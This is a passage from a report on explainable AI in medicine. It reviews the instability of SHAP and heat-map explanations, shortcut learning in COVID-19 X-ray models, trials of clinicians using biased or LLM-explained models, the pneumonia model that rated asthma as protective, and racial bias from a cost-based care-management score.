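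SHAP has a different problem. It can give different explanations of the same prediction. For a model with 30 inputs, an exact calculation would need more than 500 million sets of the other inputs for each input, so the general-purpose versions work from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran SHAP five times on each prediction with the model held fixed. For a neural network trained on a diabetes dataset of 392 people, the top input was the same in about 96% of runs. But in 30% of comparisons between two runs, the top three inputs differed by more than a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. In a much larger credit dataset, two runs gave different top inputs 43% of the time. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

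Developers can make the runs agree by summarising the background data as a few typical cases, but this can change the explanations. In the credit data, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the benchmark in 78% to 90% of the explanations made this way. Le and Ton used such a summary, with 100 typical people. They also combined the values for 500 people, which should reduce the random variation but would not remove a consistent shift.

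Retraining a model can also change its explanation. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, trained on data from the Framingham heart study. SHAP ranked systolic and diastolic blood pressure as the top two inputs in one model and near the bottom in some others. A doctor who saw only the first ranking would find it reassuring. Markus, Kors and colleagues, in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, saw similar instability in health records, where even the signs of the coefficients changed. This can happen with interpretable models too, because although the equation describes its own model faithfully, another equation fitted to similar data may give the same inputs different weights.

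Different attribution methods also give conflicting explanations. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. Analysts can then choose whichever chart looks best.

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) studied what happens to heat maps as training continues. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and COVID-19, and compared an earlier stage of training with a later one. They kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so accuracy on these images was the same by design, although the networks' overall AUROC rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99.

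They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped, as the area highlighted at both stages divided by the area highlighted at either.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The heat maps changed although the networks' predictions did not. The maps may still be faithful, because the networks' weights had also changed and the networks may have begun to use other parts of the image. It is more troubling that the choice of heat map method changed which network looked most stable. InceptionV3 did with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 did with the other method, though ResNet50V2 came last with both. A supplier could therefore advertise InceptionV3 as stable by reporting only the LayerCAM figure.

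### X-ray models that read hospital markings

The best argument for attributions is that they help developers find faults, and early COVID-19 research is a good example. Several teams had reported that their neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. These were diagnostic models for images, but a risk model with a ward code among its inputs can also learn shortcuts.

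In the training data, the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, while the 408 images with it came from scientific publications and websites. An image's source therefore predicted the disease perfectly, and a model could use visible differences between the sources instead of signs of disease.

The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted only those Spanish patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 according to a radiologist. Networks trained on the Spanish data also failed on X-rays from the original sources, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

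Heat maps then suggested a reason. Many highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark left or right, or the image's edges and corners. These features differed between the two sources and had nothing to do with the disease. Some maps highlighted the lungs, and a doctor who saw only those would have had no cause for concern.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the maps by altering the images. They swapped the letters between an image with COVID-19 and one without, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the letters raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 in the image without the disease, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the log-odds by 5.63 in the other image. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted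 risk.

External validation had revealed a problem, and the heat maps helped to identify it. DeGrave and colleagues also argue that external validation could miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common in men everywhere, or if very sick patients everywhere had their X-rays taken from the front, a network could use sex or beam direction to predict COVID-19 and still pass external validation. They therefore call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in the clinic.

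The study supports using attributions during development more than it supports showing them at the bedside. The maps were mixed, and the letters were shown to matter only by a swapping experiment that no doctor could run during care. Markus and colleagues similarly think that explanations can help people detect and correct problems but are not sufficient by themselves, and that developers may also need extensive external validation.

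The conditional version of SHAP can help developers even though it credits inputs that a model never uses. Suppose a hospital removes deprivation from a risk model to avoid bias. If conditional SHAP still gives deprivation a large share of the credit, other inputs are probably standing in for it. Chen and colleagues suggest this use, though they note that simply checking the correlations can reveal the same thing.

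One such lead in Le and Ton's results is that employment ranked first for eight diseases. They could have followed it up by removing everyone who was unable to work, retraining the networks and measuring how much accuracy fell. A large fall would have suggested that the networks were recognising people already disabled by their disease.

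## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch a bad model

DeGrave and colleagues could run experiments on a model, but a doctor with a patient waiting can only look at the explanation and decide whether to believe the prediction. Several teams have tested how well clinicians do this by giving them a model that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation.

### A model that read old age as pneumonia

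Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the most direct test in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

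Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an example in which this model's heat map highlights bone, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs.

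Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could have been chance. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have offset less than two thirds of the harm, so the trial makes it very unlikely that heat maps could offset all of it, though they might still help somewhat.

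The clinicians still followed the biased model's predictions, even though its odd-looking heat maps should have warned them. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Someone who doesn't know that a network can estimate a patient's age from bone has little reason to see a bright patch on a collarbone as a warning.

The US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations depends on clinicians being able to do this kind of checking. The exemption does not cover software that analyses images, so this trial is only indirect evidence about exempt software.

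### Lay people and doctors judging skin

The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on how training affects people's response to explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. The model was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, participants saw only that, or also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a large language model (LLM).

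AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each group.

| Explanation | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. This over-reliance helped here only because the model was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a model that was right half the time, the bare prediction would lower their accuracy by about 3 points and the text by about 4. The text would be better than no explanation only if the model were right more than 58% of the time. Anyone deciding whether to show the text would therefore first need to validate the model to find out how accurate it is on the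 people who will use it.

The LLM's text rarely described signs that were not in the picture. More often, it applied vague criteria to features that were only partly present. For example, when a harmless but irregular mole was wrongly predicted to be melanoma, the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves as support.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors typed in their diagnoses for photographs of a wide range of skin diseases. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not mislead the doctors, and that they did best with the prediction alone and benefited least from LLM text. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against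 it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

That may be true, but the doctors also had little accuracy to lose. They started at 11.5%, so they could not have dropped by 21 points as the lay people did. Even the 11.3-point drop that Jabbour's clinicians had, from a baseline of 73%, would have left them getting almost every case wrong. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing their two experiments directly, and they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect of persuasive explanations as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

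Both the doctors and the lay people did worse on the cases the model got wrong if they saw its advice before making their own judgement. Zewe reports a suggestion that users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results in favor of explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists were each asked to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The other groups each got advice from GPT-4 in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

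The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice give that conclusion little support. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it came alone. The reasoning did make them more likely to accept some correct diagnoses.

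GPT-4 also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15. One more correct case could raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, even if nobody read the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues counted only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right. In a separate analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the radiologists still did better with the reasoning. So the reasoning may help, but probably by less than 7.2 points, and there is little sign that it helps radiologists reject bad advice.

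When the AI's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The list backfired even though it resembles good clinical practice, in which doctors consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

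### Good explanations for wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) separated the quality of an explanation from the quality of the AI's advice. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came with no explanation on 20 images, a heat map on 20, text on 20 and both on 20. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was, not how faithful it was to the model.

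Over all the images, the type of explanation made no significant difference, because opposing effects cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were about 6 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map, and 7 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people did better with text, because they were more willing to agree with the AI despite the poor explanation.

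The most dangerous combination was wrong advice with a fairly correct explanation. For example, the AI could accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Participants were 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI when it gave this kind of explanation than when it gave none.

Explanations helped when correct advice came with good explanations and wrong advice came with poor ones. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with text and a heat map together than with no explanation. A hospital could not rely on this benefit without knowing how often its own model produces good explanations for wrong predictions.

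Participants liked text explanations best and heat maps least. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four versions were equally accurate.

### When the explanation adds almost nothing

Explanations can also fail because they are redundant. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctors gave an answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing a heat map. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map. The second increase, equivalent to one more correct scan for every five doctors, was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

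Unfaithful heat maps probably don't explain this, because Jin and colleagues had compared 16 heat map methods and chosen the one that best reflected how the model worked. The AI got three of the 25 scans wrong, so a doctor who followed it on the other 22 and caught all three errors would have scored 100%. Instead, the doctors' answers moved towards the AI's, and their final accuracy almost exactly matched its 88.0%. Jin and colleagues think the heat maps failed because they gave no reasons and described no clinical features. A surgeon could see which part of the scan had affected the AI's prediction, but not why.

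The order of the steps may have hidden some benefit of the heat map, because the doctors had already answered twice before seeing it and may not have wanted to reconsider.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different type of explanation. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had matched. The further improvement from adding explanations was again not statistically significant, although a study of ten people could easily miss a modest effect. The model's error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

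Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues had asked beforehand about factors such as age, experience and opinion of AI, but none predicted who would benefit. Explanations made the group slightly more confident but did not significantly change how often people relied on the model appropriately.

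### Explanations a doctor can check

Other experiments have found clear benefits. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites work by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than those with only a black box. The paper argues that an explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones even if it does not reproduce the model's reasoning. People also rely on human experts' explanations, though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

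This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unfaithful explanation must be useless. But if the explanation does not describe the model, the only reason to display it is that doctors make better decisions with it, and a supplier can show that only by testing doctors with it. The paper also concedes that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on spurious correlations, which is the failure that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

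Skin cancer research suggests that explanations could be more useful if they pointed to the signs clinicians themselves look for. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of the signs dermatologists use. It names the signs and outlines where it found them, so a dermatologist can look at the same spot and disagree. In an experiment with 116 clinicians, these explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but neither increase shows that the diagnoses were better. A later study of dermatologist-like explanations, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did report an improvement in accuracy.

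Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in their review of 51 imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Several studies linked explanations based on medical concepts or example images to better decisions as well as better opinions of the AI. Heat maps and other feature attributions more often improved only opinions, and their effect on decisions was unclear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile". In the skin study, example images also increased over-reliance among lay people.

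### From images to risk scores

Nearly all these experiments used images, and in all of them clinicians were identifying something the patient already had. A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding can look at the scan again. Ruth's surgeon can't check a 12% risk of death this way, because nobody can see whether it should have been 20%. Doctors may therefore find it harder to catch a wrong risk score than a wrong diagnosis. An explanation also wouldn't reveal that every prediction is too high, as with the 4C score in Leiden.

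On the other hand, the explanation of a risk score names its inputs, so a ward code would be easier to notice than a bright patch on a bone. But naming the inputs would not help with every shortcut. The heat map for Jabbour's biased model at least looked wrong. If the model had been a risk score, its explanation would have listed "age 84" as the main reason for predicting pneumonia, and most doctors would have accepted that, since pneumonia is common in old age.

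Trials that give clinicians a faulty risk score, with and without an explanation, are hard to find. The closest experiments are about choosing treatments. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, listing the most important inputs alongside an AI's suggestion did not make doctors significantly more likely to follow it. Several participants said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible, so at least some had read them critically. The paper also cites an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. Nicolson and colleagues cite research on choosing antidepressants, possibly the same experiment, in which explanations of incorrect predictions made treatment decisions worse.

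These results agree with Jabbour's, but they concern drug recommendations rather than probabilities. A trial of risk scores would have to measure whether doctors cross a treatment threshold for the right patients. It could use a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which shuffled the contributions in an insulin model's explanations so that they were assigned to the wrong inputs, without telling the clinicians. If doctors made the same decisions with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations would not be influencing them.

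## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Clinicians with a patient waiting often fail to catch a bad model, but developers have more time to check. In one famous case, researchers inspected a pneumonia model before any hospital used it and found that it dangerously rated asthma as protective. Testing the model on patients from other hospitals probably would not have revealed the problem.

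### Choosing patients to treat at home

In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of test patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

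One of the eight methods produced if-then rules, such as one that labels patients under 23 low-risk if the oxygen pressure in their blood is above 47.5. The project's clinicians wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, found a set of rules that met this standard. The rules labelled 1,521 test patients (35%) low-risk, and 15 of them died.

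*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This contradicted medical knowledge, but it was true in the data. Patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home.

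Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, where neural networks were the most accurate models. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, perhaps by retraining them without the asthma patients, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the developers could see the negative weight and change it.

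This choice gave up some predictive accuracy. On one of the project's datasets, the AUROC was 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression, though the gap was only about 0.02 on the dataset of 14,199 patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, tested 11 models on data that included patients treated at home, and a neural network again did best. They argued that even small gains in accuracy matter for such a common disease, because hospital care costs 18 to 28 times as much as home care.

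### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as a black box but that people could read. They used a generalised additive model (GAM):

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g turns this probability into log-odds, and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much the input xⱼ adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. In ordinary logistic regression every curve is a straight line, whereas a GAM fits the shape of each curve to the data. The curve for temperature, for example, is low between 36°C and 40°C and rises steeply for very high fevers.

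The full version of the model, called GA²M, also has terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as coloured grids. It has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs and 10 for pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The software builds the curves from many small decision trees and centres each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value therefore means an input raises the patient's risk above the baseline.

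Nadia, an invented 45-year-old, has pneumonia and asthma. The baseline score is about −2.2, a risk of 10%, and her age contributes −0.27. Suppose asthma contributes −0.6 and her other terms cancel out. Her total is then −3.07, a risk of 4.4%. If the hospital sends home everyone below 5%, she goes home. But her doctor can look at the asthma term alone, see that it lowers her score, and work out that her risk would be 7.8% without it.

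Caruana and colleagues compared the AUROC of their models with those of other methods. They also predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data from nearly 300,000 patients and 3,956 inputs.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
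| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable models did about as well as the black boxes or better. The comparison leaves out the neural network the original team had rejected, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it about level with GA²M. The pneumonia figures come from a random split of the same patients, so they are internal validation, and the paper does not report calibration.

### Other odd patterns

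GA²M also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed removing or editing the terms if further investigation confirmed this.

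The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might be an artefact, or doctors might treat patients over 85 differently.

The heart rate curve shows no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, and that 91% had a heart rate of zero. They called this a surprising aspect of the data. The curve led them to the problem, but they could also have found it in the 1997 paper, which explains in a note under its list of variables that the database records both normal and missing values as zero.

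### Why other hospitals would confirm the pattern

Suppose a second hospital also sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Of 1,000 patients like Nadia, about 44 die, as the model predicts, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) is 1. Stratified validation would not reveal the problem, because the predictions are correct for patients with asthma as a group.

The model's predictions for asthma patients become wrong if a hospital uses them to withhold the extra care that made them correct. If 150 of these patients died after being sent home, the ratio of observed to expected deaths would be 3.4. An analyst could get an earlier warning by testing the model at a hospital that gives asthma patients no extra care, but might attribute the poor result to local differences and simply recalibrate the model.

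Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe the mistake as applying a model to the wrong question. The model estimates how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, but the doctor wants to know what would happen without that care. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, also warn that patients can be at low risk under current care because that care is adequate. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcomes that analysts later use to test it.

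The original researchers knew that their data covered only hospital patients. The 1997 paper states the assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. It explains that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical, and suggests a trial in which only some doctors have access to the model. A careful reader could therefore have seen the general danger without looking at any model. The asthma rule went further by identifying a particular group of patients who could be harmed.

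### Patterns that nobody questions

The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew. A distortion in the expected direction would be much harder to notice. If doctors treated older patients less aggressively, part of the rise in the age curve would come from weaker treatment, but the curve would look right because doctors expect older patients to die more often. A hospital might then use the high scores as a reason to give older patients less intensive care.

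Caruana and colleagues considered different treatment as an explanation for the jump at age 86 only because they could see the jump. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing GAMs, smooths out the increase between ages 81 and 87 to make the model safer. The new curve looks more natural, but if doctors did treat the oldest patients differently, the edit removes a sign of that difference.

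Readers can also accept a sensible interpretation that the data do not support. GA²M gives a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, is recorded as zero. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. That may be true, but a zero can also mean that the result was normal, and the database does not show which.

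### What should replace the asthma term?

Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Here is how each choice would affect 1,000 patients like Nadia, assuming 44 would die if all received intensive care and 150 would die if all stayed at home.

| Asthma term | Predicted risk | O/E ratio with intensive care | O/E ratio at home |
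| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.6, as learned | 4.4% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 0, removed | 7.8% | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| +0.6, redrawn | 13.4% | 0.33 | 1.1 |

Both edits raise Nadia's predicted risk above 5%, so she stays in hospital. But they also make the model look worse in an ordinary external validation, because the patients with asthma in that data also got intensive care and few of them died. An analyst who relied only on the validation would therefore reverse the edits.

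The choice between the two edits can also change whether a patient is kept in hospital. If Nadia's other results were good enough to lower her total by 1, her risk would be 3.0% with the term removed and 5.4% with it redrawn, so only the second edit would keep her in hospital. *Interpretability, Then What?* removes the term and calls this a conservative edit, since one might argue that asthma should raise the risk. But removing the term still means making a medical claim that asthma makes no difference once the other inputs are known.

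Choosing the right value requires knowing how patients with asthma would do at home, and the model doesn't contain that information. Even the reason for the pattern is uncertain. Caruana and colleagues state that intensive care saved these patients but give no figures on their treatment. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) calls this explanation the "likely cause" and says it came from conversations with physicians. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) goes further and claims that all the asthma patients received aggressive care.

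Another possible reason is that doctors admitted people with asthma when their pneumonia was milder. The model would show the same drop in risk for asthma, but home treatment would be less dangerous for many of these patients.

Asthma is also associated with lower mortality in other illnesses. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that 21.6% of patients with severe sepsis and stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that hospitalised patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without. More intensive treatment might explain these results, but so might other differences between the patients.

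Editing the asthma term may also leave part of the apparent protective effect in place, because the pneumonia model has separate inputs for wheezing and chronic lung disease that may carry some of it. If the developers deleted asthma and retrained the model, those inputs could carry more of the effect.

Lasko and colleagues credit the readable model with exposing the problem, but object that changing the weight only patches a model built to answer the wrong question. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to predict the risk under each treatment the doctor is considering. For pneumonia, that means one estimate for treatment at home and another for treatment in hospital. Outside randomised trials, developers need data on patients who had each treatment and methods that account for why doctors chose it.

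### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of adding explanations to black boxes. Like Babic and colleagues, she points out that these explanations cannot match the model perfectly. If an explanation is wrong for a tenth of cases and users do not know which tenth, she thinks they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

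Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that reading a model can improve accuracy because it helps developers find faults in the data. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A doctor who reads the list of inputs to the pneumonia model can see that none records whether anyone at home could look after the patient.

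Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The studies of Epic's second sepsis model included no fair comparison with an interpretable model.

The pneumonia results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, at least for the 14,199 patients. The evidence is less clear for the project's other dataset, where the neural networks beat logistic regression by 0.09 and Caruana and colleagues report no GAM results. Rudin also accepts that readable models can take more work and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. Her rule would have favoured GA²M over an equally accurate black box, but someone would still have had to read the asthma term and understand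 why it was dangerous.

### What counts as inherently explainable

Rudin thinks that interpretability depends on the field and cannot have a single definition, but she says that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. By that measure, even the pneumonia model, with 56 terms, is too large to take in as a whole, and the readmission model has more than 4,000. To deal with this, Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much each raises a particular patient's risk. A doctor can then read the top of the list but may miss a harmful term further down.

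Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test for whether a model is inherently explainable. Someone must divide the model into parts, state what each part does, and give evidence that each statement is true of the model. They must then do the same for how the parts combine, until the explanation covers the whole model. The intended audience must be able to understand the explanation and use it for its purpose. A model that fails the test might still be explainable in some other way.

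A small decision tree passes easily because each patient follows exactly one path. A regression with 10,000 inputs probably fails. Each coefficient is easy to explain, but a reader learns almost nothing from being told that all 10,000 effects add up, unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups. A small neural network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer has no obvious parts to explain. With four inputs and two layers of 16 units, it has 336 connections and about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of them.

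The test concerns only whether the explanation is true of the model. Merry and colleagues write that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". The pneumonia model could pass with its asthma term unchanged, because "asthma lowers the predicted risk" is true of the model.

Their own example shows how a complete explanation can mislead. They explain PREDICT, a model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, by describing its 12 inputs, the four groups they fall into and how everything combines. One group, "treatment effects", covers medication. Van Geloven and colleagues calculated PREDICT's estimate for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets. Her estimated risk was 11%, but it fell to 8% when they changed only the entry for the tablets to "no". The likely reason is that doctors prescribe the tablets to people with a history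 of high blood pressure, which the model does not record. Someone who took the group's label literally would conclude that the woman should stop taking her tablets.

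## The care-management score that used cost to stand for illness

Researchers could find the asthma problem by reading the pneumonia model, because asthma was one of its inputs. A model's label, the outcome it is trained to predict, is not an input, so a person can follow every step of the model without noticing that the label is wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this fault in a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the score predicted which patients would cost the most.

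### Who gets extra help

The score is used to select patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and other support. By industry estimates, scores of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the academic hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to a primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

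Obermeyer and colleagues had data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They had the score's inputs, predictions and label, and the patients' later health records. Outsiders rarely get this much information about a commercial product.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier research, the HbA1c difference alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

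Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, but they should have had an even larger share of the places because they were much sicker, with 1.9 chronic conditions on average compared with 1.2 for white patients. Comparing only the two percentages would have suggested that the score favoured them.

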